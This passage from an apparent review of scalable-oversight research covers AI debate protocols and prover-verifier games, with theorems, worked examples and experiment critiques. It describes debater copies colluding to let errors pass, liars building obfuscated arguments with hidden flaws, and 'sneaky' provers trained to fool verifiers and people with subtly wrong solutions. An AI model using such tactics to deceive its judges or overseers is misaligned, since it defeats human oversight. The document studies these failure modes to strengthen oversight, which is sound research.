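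More seriously, the two copies might cooperate. Bob could notice an error in Alice's solution and keep quiet about it. The reward gives him no reason to, because their rewards always add up to 1 and his silence loses him votes. He would need some goal outside the game, such as protecting a plan that both copies favour. If he mentioned the error, training would reinforce doing so, so collusion can last only if he consistently avoids pointing out such errors. This makes collusion a form of exploration hacking, which is why Buhl and colleagues put so much weight on guarantees against exploration hacking. They also worry that a model standing in for human judges could join the collusion.

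Brown-Cohen and Kenton agree that debate gives a reliable signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They propose starting early, with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and relying on the reward to keep them from learning to. This is plausible, but debate then has to prevent collusion, since it may not be able to fix a model that already colludes.

Existing experiments barely test for collusion between debaters. When Kenton and colleagues instructed both players to mislead, Bob at first let some of Alice's obvious errors pass, but training still raised her accuracy. Brown and colleagues encouraged collusion more directly. They ruled it out as the cause of the slow recovery because the debaters agreed less often on the subject where they were supposed to underperform. In both experiments, the models had only an instruction to cooperate and no goal of their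 own that cooperation would serve. A stronger test would start with a model that has learned such a goal and knows that its opponent is a copy of itself. The experimenters could then replace Bob with an independently trained critic and see whether it finds errors that Bob let pass.

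## Long disputes and the cost of honest play

In the dispute over eight numbers, Bob could always point to the wrong half because he knew the correct sums. Premises 4 and 5 assume that honest debaters can do something similar in general, so that disputes narrow to a checkable claim without requiring much more effort from the honest side than from the liar. Both premises fail if a liar can produce an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw an honest opponent can't find.

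### Physics debates between people

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described this problem after running debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning and had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The debates were recursive. A debater supported an answer with several smaller claims, and the opponent objected to one of them. The next round was only about that claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

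Barnes and Christiano added many of the rules because dishonest debaters kept finding ways to stop disputes from narrowing. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement early and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which claim the debate has moved on to. A dishonest debater then has to settle on a meaning in advance or risk contradicting the copy. In debates between people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate played the copy.

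Another rule concerned nearly certain claims, which are common in long arguments. Suppose a step has a 98 percent chance of being right, and the honest debater says 98 percent while the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent. If the judge picks whoever turns out to be closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the honest debater does better on average, scoring about −0.10 to the dishonest debater's −0.18.

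These rules did not help against obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they were studying. In their examples, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, the early rounds gave no clue which branch contained the mistake, and finding it seemed to require checking every claim. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two already had about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a final claim to side with the honest debater.

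People who knew the subject gave this demonstration, and they reported no success rates. A commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tried this systematically. The tactic was also less obviously useful in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater has easier tricks.

### Building an argument with one hidden flaw

The recipe is simple enough to write down in formal logic. Alice has to defend a false claim F. She chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle, such as whether some enormous number has an even number of prime factors. She then makes two claims:

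- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition is never met. Alice can split each claim again in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, one of which is false. Each is equally likely to be the false one, and even Alice doesn't know which it is.

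The debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She assumes the sub-claim and repeats the process. Eventually, she is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, isn't prime, but nobody has published its prime factors. Alice claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular argument to fool anyone, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so his failure to find the flaw proves little. But a physicist may have only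 a feeling, based on many solved problems, that Alice's approach is needlessly messy, and that is much harder to prove to a judge.

### The chance that a spot check finds the flaw

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a random check of k steps finds it with probability k/1,000. With m flaws, the probability is

1 − C(1000 − m, k) / C(1000, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

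| Flaws among 1,000 steps | 10 checked | 100 checked | 500 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Passing a spot check is also weak evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose a judge thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain a single flaw, and a check of 100 random steps would miss that flaw 90 percent of the time. If all 100 steps pass, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 50 percent to only 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53 percent.

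Halving the argument doesn't help if Bob has to guess which half contains the flaw. Ten halvings narrow the argument to a single step, and he reaches the flawed one in about one debate out of 1,000. He would need about 3,000 debates for a 95 percent chance of finding it, whereas reading the whole argument takes 1,000 checks. Alice wins nearly every debate, and training rewards her for winning.

Bob could truthfully tell the judge that the argument has a flaw somewhere but that any given step is almost certainly fine. But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. A judge who believes Bob will reject every long argument, and one who believes Alice will accept the obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust only arguments that are small enough to check or robust enough that only many flaws would make them wrong, as in the last row of the table.

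### Writing out the whole argument

A model can check 1,000 steps much more easily than a person can, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* relies on this difference. Suppose a system needs T steps to solve a problem when it doesn't have to convince anyone. Alice writes out all T steps, Bob names one he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step and the earlier results it depends on. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by checking them all.

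For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only in proportion to T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. Both limits hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. If the computation has a thousand steps, Bob makes a thousand checks and a person makes one. Alice couldn't use the factoring trick here, because a complete check of the possible factors of RSA-2048 would be far too long to write.

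The protocol has demanding conditions, though. Bob has to predict how a person would judge each step, and the paper concedes that this may overestimate the models' ability. Alice also needs an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. A system that recognises an answer from patterns in its training data may have no such argument, or only one that is too long to write. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls the requirement a significant sacrifice. A system that writes software would have to document why every piece of the code works, whereas in a recursive debate it only has to defend the part under attack.

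People also disagree with each other, so the protocol has a version for human judgements that vary at random. For example, Alice might be reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes a study and estimates that 75 percent of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects to her estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

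This version requires that small changes in people's answers have little effect on the conclusion. If the probability of any single answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result must shift by less than Kδ, for some fairly small K. An average over many answers meets this condition, but whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because one changed answer reverses it. The number of human judgements grows with K² and is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't depend on T. For K = 1, the constants in the published protocol come to about 20 million judgements for one disputed step. A practical version would presumably need far fewer, so the theorem shouldn't be used to estimate how many judgements it would take.

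### Giving odds instead of naming the flaw

Prover–estimator debate goes back to recursive splitting and gives Bob an easier job. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A round works as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob states how likely the sub-claims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
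4. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she named its direction correctly and loses that amount if she didn't.

Alice can earn similar rewards in earlier rounds if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one. Before the first round, she also has a chance of a small reward based on how well her answer agrees with Bob's estimate for the original question.

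The same 1,000-step argument is split into ten parts, each with ten smaller parts of ten steps. Bob knows that there is one flaw but not where it is, so he gives each of the ten parts a 90 percent chance of being right. Alice picks one to split, and he gives each of its smaller parts 99 percent. She splits one of those, and he gives each step 99.9 percent. Alice says that the estimate for one step is too low, and a person checks that step. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the step is right and Alice gains 0.001, and in the other case it is flawed and she loses 0.999. Her average gain is zero, so Bob doesn't need to find the flaw.

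Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can give estimates that she can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. The only substantial reward left to her is the one at the start, which she earns more often by answering correctly.

However, a dishonest Bob can treat a sound argument the same way, saying the conclusion is false while giving every step a 99.9 percent chance of being right. Honest Alice can show that any step is right, but she gains only 0.001 by doing so. The protocol partly makes up for this by raising the stakes each round, so that catching Bob late outweighs what Alice lost earlier, but it also needs a condition on her argument.

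### Stable arguments

That condition is stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means the conclusion is less sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. The errors may be correlated in any way, so the definition covers a mistake that many studies share.

In the earlier example with 99 papers, overturning a majority of 66 takes 17 errors, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With a majority of 50, ρ is 50. When ten steps must all be right, ρ is 10. With d layers of splitting, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d. The table shows this for three layers.

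| How each claim is split | ρ | ρ³ | Claims in the bottom layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 papers, 66 in favour | 3.9 | 59 | 970,299 |
| 99 papers, 50 in favour | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| 10 steps that must all be right | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The saving is very large in the first row but zero in the last, so the protocol doesn't help when every step of an argument matters. Alice will then tend to lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer kind of failure, because a dishonest Alice still can't benefit from an unstable argument.

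The first version of the main theorem was false because of how it defined stability. The corrected theorem still has limitations that are easy to miss in debate-sized examples. The bound on Bob's computing power contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of sub-claims in a split. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the protocol needs small splits, although the most natural stable arguments draw on many studies. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the correct answers, which would take exponential computing power to get, so training would have to find him some other way.

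### A right to object to fragile arguments

Li and colleagues replaced the estimates with a simpler rule. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses. Otherwise, he draws one sub-claim at random for the next round, using probabilities he can compute efficiently from her split.

If Alice is lying, Bob's draw has at least a 1 in ρ chance of hitting a false sub-claim in each layer. With ρ = 4 and three layers, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in each debate, so about 190 debates give him a 95 percent chance of catching her at least once. He doesn't need to know where the error is. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does. In prover–estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's,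 so Li and colleagues expect their own game to be more stable in training.

They also prove that if the best available way to split a claim has sensitivity ρ in each of d layers, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed sub-claim reliably. The proof assumes that the protocol treats human judgement as a black box, with no known pattern in how people answer. Under that assumption, better rules can't help with a question that has only long, fragile arguments. This theoretical result fairly closely matches the pessimistic conclusion that Barnes and Christiano drew from their physics debates.

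### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Suppose a computation consists of s simple logical operations with two inputs each. Alice writes down every result and Bob points to one he disputes. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which is about log₂ s bits long, and three more bits for the disputed result and its two inputs. For a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits.

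The judge can't do much better, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least about log₂ n bits. Choosing at random which bits to read hardly lowers this number.

This is encouraging about human time, but it leaves out how much computation honest play requires, because the debaters in these proofs have unlimited computing power. In an obfuscated argument of 1,000 simple operations, 13 bits would be enough to expose Alice, but Bob doesn't know which 13 bits. The paper lists two open problems: debaters with limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

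### Are the arguments people need robust?

How useful the newer protocols are depends on how many important questions have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that many questions in empirical science and law do, because conclusions there rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Mathematical proofs are fragile, but a computer can check them if the debaters write them in a formal language. The researchers hope that all relevant problems fall into one of these two groups. They also argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements.

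Barnes and Christiano were less hopeful. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough, and noted that experts are often right to be 90 percent confident in something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. In the code-review example of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice supports her program with many tests, so that no single one is decisive. This works well for ordinary bugs, but a deliberate fault that appears only on one rare input could pass every test. The claim that no such fault exists looks more like the factoring problem than like a review of 99 papers.

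People disagree more about the wider problem. In an August 2026 discussion written up in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of systems much more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving, who co-wrote several of the protocols above, signalled strong disagreement. The theorems are compatible with both positions because they show that oversight can require few resources when stable arguments exist, but not how often a system far more capable than its judges would have such an argument.

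### What the experiments have tried

Most of the language-model debates in earlier sections lasted one to three rounds of free text, and the judge decided on the exchange as a whole. The rules didn't require debaters to split a claim or restrict the next round to one part of it. Extra speeches made almost no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, helped on two of Arcadia Alignment's three tasks, and helped only the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' training runs. Even where extra speeches helped, the disputes may not have narrowed, since a good rebuttal can persuade a judge without making the disputed claim any smaller. Word limits also left dishonest debaters little room for an obfuscated argument.

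Some experiments report how much computing a debate used in total, but none measured how much more the honest side needs as an argument gets longer, which is what premise 5 is about.

Guan and Hou came closest to testing prover–estimator debate, but they didn't train their estimator to win, so their results provide little evidence about the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work, and Li and colleagues report none. Li and colleagues do cite a large-scale method for training mathematical reasoning, by Shao and others in 2025, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique. This method has two levels of dispute but doesn't search for one flaw through many layers. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) had many agents look for different kinds of sabotage in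 research code. The agents beat a lone judge by a margin within the noise, but they divided the work between them rather than debating recursively.

The physics debates of 2020 therefore remain the most relevant evidence on obfuscated arguments, and they involved people.

### What a direct test would measure

A test would need long arguments with flaws that the experimenters know how to find but the honest debater doesn't. The honest debater should have good independent evidence that the conclusion is false, as Bob does when a quick calculation shows that a number has factors. Number problems are convenient because the experimenters can make each number by multiplying primes, so they already know its factors. But a judge may learn to distrust that style of argument, so the test should also include problems from physics, program analysis or a similar field.

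Experimenters should pair each flawed argument with a sound one of the same length and style, and report the results for the two separately. A judge who rejects every long argument would catch all the obfuscated ones but would also reject the sound ones, which makes their verdicts useless.

Experimenters could test premise 4 by recording how often the honest debater picks the branch that contains the flaw. If a debate has ten halvings, a debater who guesses each time reaches the flaw in about 0.1 percent of debates. One who picks the right half 80 percent of the time reaches it in 11 percent, and one who does so 99 percent of the time reaches it in 90 percent. Small improvements at each split therefore make a large difference over ten splits, but judge accuracy on a three-round debate wouldn't reveal them.

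To test premise 5, the experimenters could vary the length of the argument from ten steps to a thousand or more and measure how much computation each side uses. If the computation the honest side needs to reach, say, 90 percent success grows about as fast as the computation the liar needs to build the argument, the premise holds for those players. If it grows much faster, the liar can win just by making the argument longer.

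A test of the newer protocols would also have to estimate stability, for example by changing the answers to a few sub-claims and checking whether the conclusion changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues predict that training will push Alice towards stable arguments, because she loses on average with unstable ones. Experimenters could train the same model under the Brown-Cohen rules and under ordinary recursive debate, then compare how stable its arguments are. If Alice learns to obfuscate only under the ordinary rules, that would be good evidence for the theory. It would also show that models can discover obfuscation from the reward alone, whereas so far only people have demonstrated it, and they did so deliberately.

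## Training solutions that a small model can check

In debate, an opponent has to find the flaw in a wrong argument. In a prover–verifier game, no one replies to the prover, so the solution has to be easy enough for a weak verifier to check. Kirchner and colleagues trained language models to write such solutions, then tested whether people could also check them more easily. They adapted the game from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

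### Who moves first

In the 2021 game, a verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and a prover sends it one message. The prover's score rises with the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the true answer. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the answer is "yes" and misleads it when the answer is "no".

Whether reliable proofs emerge depends on the order in which the verifier chooses a rule for responding to messages, the prover chooses a strategy for writing them, and both players learn which question they face. Anil and colleagues analysed eight orders, including two in which the players choose at the same time.

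| Order of events | Versions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier sees the question before choosing its rule | 4 | It can pick a rule that always gives that question's answer and ignores the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, then question | 1 | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| Both players at once, then question | 1 | Reliable proofs are an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
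| Verifier first, then prover and question in either order | 2 | Every equilibrium gives reliable proofs |

A prover that moves first has an incentive to send uninformative messages. Suppose the answer is "yes" half of the time, and the prover's loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the messages reveal the answer, p is zero whenever the answer is "no", so the prover's average loss is infinite. If they reveal nothing, the verifier's best choice is p = 0.5, and the prover's loss is 1. But if the verifier moves first, it can commit to accepting only valid proofs. The prover's best response is then to send a valid proof whenever one exists.

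Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small problems. In one, the verifier had to determine whether a 10 × 10 image contained a plus sign of a certain colour, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the plus sign's position if there was one, and otherwise the position of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier learned to look at that position and base its answer on what was there.

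A verifier can reach high accuracy in training without checking anything, by relying on some habit in the prover's messages that happens to accompany the right answer. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier resisted almost every attack, whereas a second verifier, trained with a fully cooperative prover, accepted every false claim. These results come from the best of four training runs, and the researchers noted that their attacks could have missed convincing false proofs.

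### Completeness, soundness and the equilibrium

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to problems with many possible answers. The verifier in their version judges a written solution. Let C(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that it does. Let π be the helpful prover and H the class of provers that might try to fool the verifier. The two conditions are:

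- **Completeness:** for every x, C(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in H and every x, if C(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

In the experiments, H contains only models from the same family as the helpful prover, because the practical question is whether one can trust a system of a given size trained in a given way. The verifier therefore doesn't have to resist every text anyone could write.

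The game has a helpful prover that should give right answers and a sneaky prover that should give wrong ones. The verifier sees solutions from both and has zero loss when its estimates match C exactly. A prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the verifier's estimate v and on q, which is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward must satisfy two conditions:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂, so fitting the role always pays more than not fitting it.
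- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one pays more.

A reward of 1 + v for solutions that fit the role and 0 for all others would meet both conditions.

The theorem concerns a verifier-first (Stackelberg) equilibrium, in which the verifier's way of scoring is fixed first, on the assumption that the provers will respond as well as they can. If H contains every possible function from problems to solutions, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they are part of such an equilibrium.

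To prove one direction, suppose the pair is complete and sound. The helpful prover earns the maximum, every wrong solution scores zero whatever the sneaky prover writes, and the verifier makes no errors, so nobody can do better. For the other direction, suppose the players are at an equilibrium where the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got some problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a right solution. If the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would earn more by switching to it, and the verifier would then have a loss. Both cases contradict the assumed equilibrium.

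The proof needs an unrestricted class of provers because it changes a prover's output on one problem while leaving its other outputs the same. A language model can't always be changed this way, because it may be unable to find the right solution, and training it on one problem changes what it writes for others. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't meet the theorem's assumptions and that nothing guarantees training will find the equilibrium. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the equivalence fails in the 2021 game when some restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed.

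The proof also assumes that the verifier's loss can reach zero. Anil and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that a complete and sound verifier exists. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* contains a parallel proof that assumes a perfect classifier is available. But a verifier that could classify every solution perfectly would hardly need a prover's explanations. The theorem therefore gives a reason to let the verifier move first, but does not show whether a small verifier can be complete and sound.

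### How the training works

The prover and verifier were both GPT-4-family models whose training had included some human-written mathematics. In the main experiment, the prover's pretraining had used about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's. The problems came from GSM, a set of grade-school word problems, and from about 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT had generated. Kirchner and colleagues split the problems in half and trained each model on a different half.

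Training runs in rounds:

1. **Collect solutions.** In the first round, they come from the untrained prover. Later rounds replace some of them with solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. Half are right and half are wrong.
2. **Train the verifier.** It learns to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. **Train the prover.** For each problem, the system assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role at random. One model plays both roles under different instructions. The sneaky instructions ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
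4. **Start again.** Both models return to their original weights. Only the pool of solutions carries over.

Old tricks stay in the pool, so the new verifier learns to reject them and the next sneaky prover has to find others.

The verifier gives each solution a score V, which can be any number. For a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, its loss is

−log σ(V_right − V_wrong) + λV²,

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) and the second term applies to each solution. If the right solution scores 2 points higher, the first term is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the first term is about 2.13. Adding the same amount to both scores wouldn't change the first term, so the second, with its small weight λ, keeps the scores centred near zero.

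### The reward for four solutions

The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem in its assigned role. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the batch average. The main reward is:

- V′ if the score is above average and the solution fits the role
- −V′ if the score is above average and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if the score is average or lower, whether or not the solution fits the role

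Four solutions might, for example, have scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which average 1. The table shows the reward each would receive if all four came from the helpful prover or all from the sneaky prover.

| Solution | V | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| B, right | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C, right | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

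A, the wrong solution that fooled the verifier, earns the helpful prover its lowest reward and the sneaky prover its highest. The helpful prover earns no more for C, which has the right answer, than for D, because the verifier found neither convincing. Even a helpful prover that is always right loses reward on its less convincing solutions, which pushes it to write more clearly, or at least in a way the verifier prefers.

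This breaks the theorem's first condition. A wrong solution with V′ = 0.1 would earn the helpful prover −0.1, which is more than it earns for C. Kirchner and colleagues prioritized convincing the verifier over fitting the role because it worked better in practice.

### Why the reward closer to the theory trained worse

They also tried a reward closer to the theorem's conditions. A solution that fits the prover's role earns its score V, and any other solution earns a fixed −2, below almost all of the verifier's scores. The helpful prover would then earn 2 for B, 0 for C and −2 for either wrong solution, so both correct solutions earn more than the wrong ones.

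If training makes the verifier more robust, the sneaky prover should need more steps in each round to fool it. It did with the main reward, but with the alternative reward the number of steps fell between the second and fourth rounds and rose again only later.

The likely reason is that the two roles came to write in different styles. Under the alternative reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but only slowly learned to be convincing. If sneaky solutions look different from helpful ones, a verifier can tell right from wrong by style and never learn to look for errors. Anil and colleagues had warned about this kind of "tell".

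Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess whether the helpful or the sneaky prover had written a solution. With the alternative reward, the model could easily tell the two apart throughout training. With the main reward, it could tell them apart by the end of the first round, but its accuracy was close to chance in the last. The main reward probably makes the provers harder to distinguish because it penalises the sneaky prover when its wrong solution is unconvincing, so that prover has to keep sounding like the helpful one.

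This explanation fits the evidence, but Kirchner and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis. They also chose the mix of old and new solutions to suit the main reward and reused it for the alternative, which may have disadvantaged the alternative.

### Verifiers became harder to fool

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and the sneaky prover took longer to find wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. Because the two roles share weights, learning to be helpful may have slowed the sneaky prover down. So Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers, some with only the sneaky role and others with no role and a reward only for high scores.

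These attackers also needed more training steps to fool verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers, as measured by pretraining compute, resisted better. After the first round, no attacker fooled a verifier one-hundredth the size of the prover within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack could still fool a verifier one-thousandth the prover's size until round 4, the last of the five rounds tested.

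The wrong solutions also became subtler. In an early round, the sneaky solution to a problem about lemonade was a rambling discussion of why someone might sell it. In a problem from a later round, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. They need 2.875 gallons, so they should buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution's only error is to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, which it rounds up to four gallons, for a cost of $100 each. GPT-4's ratings of short passages fit this pattern. Over the rounds, the average passage in a sneaky solution was rated more valid, while the worst passage was still rated clearly wrong.

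Training went about equally well with verifiers from one-thousandth to about one-sixtieth of the prover's size, but it failed with the smallest and largest verifiers. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. One of these provers answered a question about a man's age with "385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't become more robust.

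Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier couldn't check the solutions. When the two models are equally large, the sneaky prover may be able to predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers can't rule out poor training settings as the cause in either case. If the pattern is real, a developer would need a verifier in the right size range, and nobody knows where a person would fall in that range. Matching verifier size to human ability could be difficult, since a small model may be better than people at arithmetic and worse at noticing that an answer makes no sense.

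### Forty-five seconds per solution

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover only to get the right answer, with no verifier. It reached high accuracy, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible.

The main human test compared solutions from this model, the starting model and the helpful prover of each round. Seventy-five people made 15,983 judgements. They had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, so guessing would be right about half the time. The order was random, participants got no feedback on their judgements, and nobody worked for more than four hours in total. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four people who did no better than chance, and problems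 for which a model had produced only right or only wrong solutions.

People checking the model's solutions became slower and less accurate as correctness-only training went on. Their errors nearly doubled, according to OpenAI's 2024 summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*. Both effects were strongest on problems the model often got wrong, which is worrying because those are the problems where people most need to catch mistakes.

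Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the starting model's.

The 45-second time limit probably explains part of the contrast with correctness-only training. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a person can read only about 180 words in that time. People judged solutions from as late as step 7,000 of correctness-only training, and by step 8,000 some solutions were so long that they hit the maximum length. Some people may have run out of time and guessed. A test without a time limit would show how much of the problem was length and how much was confusing reasoning.

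Another weakness in the scoring is that the instructions told people to judge whether the whole solution was valid, while the training method counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right. If the test used the same labels, someone who noticed a real error in a solution that reached the right answer by luck would have lost credit for it. A judge can also get credit for rejecting a flawed solution without finding the actual flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments can't detect this, because they record only whether the judge rejected the solution.

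### The flawed test of sneaky solutions

The wrong solutions in the main test were the helpful prover's unintentional mistakes. The only human evidence on deliberately misleading solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit. Participants caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds.

This pilot's result is suggestive at best. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be flawed because people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have changed their performance. Fatigue would produce the same decline as subtler errors, while practice could have hidden part of the decline.

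If the decline is real, training could leave a developer with a small verifier that catches the tricks and a large model that has practised fooling people. The verifier becomes more robust because it trains on the sneaky prover's best attempts, but people get no such training. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model under different instructions. A developer might keep the sneaky role to teach people or other models to find errors, but would then have to make sure that the deployed model doesn't take on that role.

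### How far the results transfer to people

Kirchner and colleagues found it surprising that solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people to check. This is good evidence of transfer in one setting: grade-school mathematics, people under time pressure, and a single pairing of prover and verifier. The solutions came from a prover trained to produce correct solutions, so the result is closer to evidence of completeness for human judges than of soundness.

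The experiment also can't fully show that the verifier caused the improvement. The starting model had learned from human-written mathematics, and its solutions were already easy to follow. Any method that kept the prover close to that style, or penalised length, might have kept its solutions legible. In a version where the prover had no role and earned reward only for high scores, people's accuracy didn't change significantly over the rounds. This would suggest that the two roles matter, but the result comes from the same flawed pilot.

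It would help to add comparisons with a prover trained for correctness with a penalty for length, and with one trained only for correctness until its accuracy matched the helpful prover's. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose when.

### The legibility tax

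The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They cite Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which uses the broader term "performance tax" for any capability a model loses when developers align it.

According to OpenAI, training the helpful prover improved accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives final accuracies of 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for correctness-only training. If these figures are right, the starting model's accuracy was roughly 40 percent.

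A loss of 20 points is large. Leike argues that even a 10 percent tax could be prohibitive for a company in a competitive market, though developers could tolerate much more in AI systems that do alignment research. He suggests measuring the tax by how much extra computation the model needs to recover its lost performance. If it always needs two attempts, for example, the tax is 100 percent. If each attempt has a 60 percent chance of success, two independent attempts would include a right solution 84 percent of the time, so a verifier that always picked the right one could more than make up the loss with twice the computation. In practice, attempts at the same problem tend to fail together and verifiers make mistakes, so making up the loss would take more computation than this.

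The accuracy lost by training for legibility may also be partly due to the experiment's design. The prover's written solution served as both its reasoning and its explanation, so training it to be clear also limited how it could reason. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to rewrite the result, which later work has tried. They also worry that training a model's reasoning to look good could teach it to hide its intentions, which would be another reason to separate reasoning from explanation.

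The conflict between accuracy and legibility is still relevant because developers now train reasoning models mainly to reach correct final answers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how much the reasoning of 12 such models helps weaker models, rather than people, solve the same problems. They found a weak negative correlation between this measure and accuracy.

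### Answer keys, attackers and easy problems

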